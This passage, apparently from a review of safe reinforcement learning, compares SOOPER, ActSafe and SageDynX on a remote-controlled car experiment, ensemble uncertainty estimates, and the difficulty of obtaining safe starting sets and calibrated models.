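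The hardware test used a small remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Both the motors and the position measurements had delays. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the prior policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. The controller acted 60 times per second, so it had less than 17 milliseconds per decision, about half of what SageDynX needed per plan on the laptop. SOOPER is fast enough because its policy and Q are trained networks, which are quick to evaluate.

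This goes well beyond the simulated pendulum of 2017, but five repetitions on one course are too few to establish a low accident rate. The practical version also replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement is used as the uncertainty estimate. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but that doesn't prove the model is calibrated. The experiments therefore support the method, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

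SOOPER builds on *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), which also combines a learned model with pessimism about safety and tests a version for image-based control. ActSafe guarantees a near-optimal policy after a finite time, but Wendl and colleagues point out that it first explores without regard to reward, so it may perform very poorly until then. Its safety guarantee is again about expected cost.

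### Where the safe starting point comes from

All these methods need something safe to begin with, and finding it may be the hard part. In the experiments of Koller and colleagues, the backup controller came from a linear approximation of the true system, and the pendulum's safe set came from its true region of attraction. A learner on a real machine wouldn't have this information, so the experiments show that exploration from a good safe set works, but not how to get one.

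Koller and colleagues reply that a safe set lets the learner collect its first data even when the model is poor. They also relaxed the requirement from their earlier work, so the machine may now leave the safe set under the backup controller if it stays within its limits. The SageDynX paper argues that its own assumption is comparable to the 2017 algorithm's assumption of an initial safe set. It proposes drawing possible dynamics from the model and finding one Lyapunov function that works for all of them near the equilibrium.

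This is a reasonable approach for machines that can rest somewhere. The set can be small, and near an equilibrium the standard matrix equation often gives a suitable function even with many state variables. But a very small set is hard to reach with an uncertain model, as the four-step plan in the scalar example showed. SageDynX also requires that the learner can steer between any two states in the set, and its reward guarantee requires accurate knowledge of the dynamics there.

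Wendl and colleagues suggest obtaining a prior policy from existing data or from a simulator with a known bound on how far it differs from reality. In one experiment, they trained the prior policy on two million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task, and SOOPER then improved it without exceeding the budget. For a new machine, someone would first have to collect such data safely. A simulator avoids that, but its error bound has to hold in every state the machine might reach, including those nobody has tested.

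The calibrated model is the hardest of these ingredients to justify for complex machines. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee reliable error bars for arbitrary functions, and rely on the same norm bound as the 2017 algorithm. For neural networks, Wendl and colleagues point to techniques that adjust the error bars after training by comparing predictions with data. These techniques can correct the average error in situations similar to the data, but they can't show that the networks will disagree in a new situation. If all the networks make the same mistake there, the program won't detect a need for the fallback policy.
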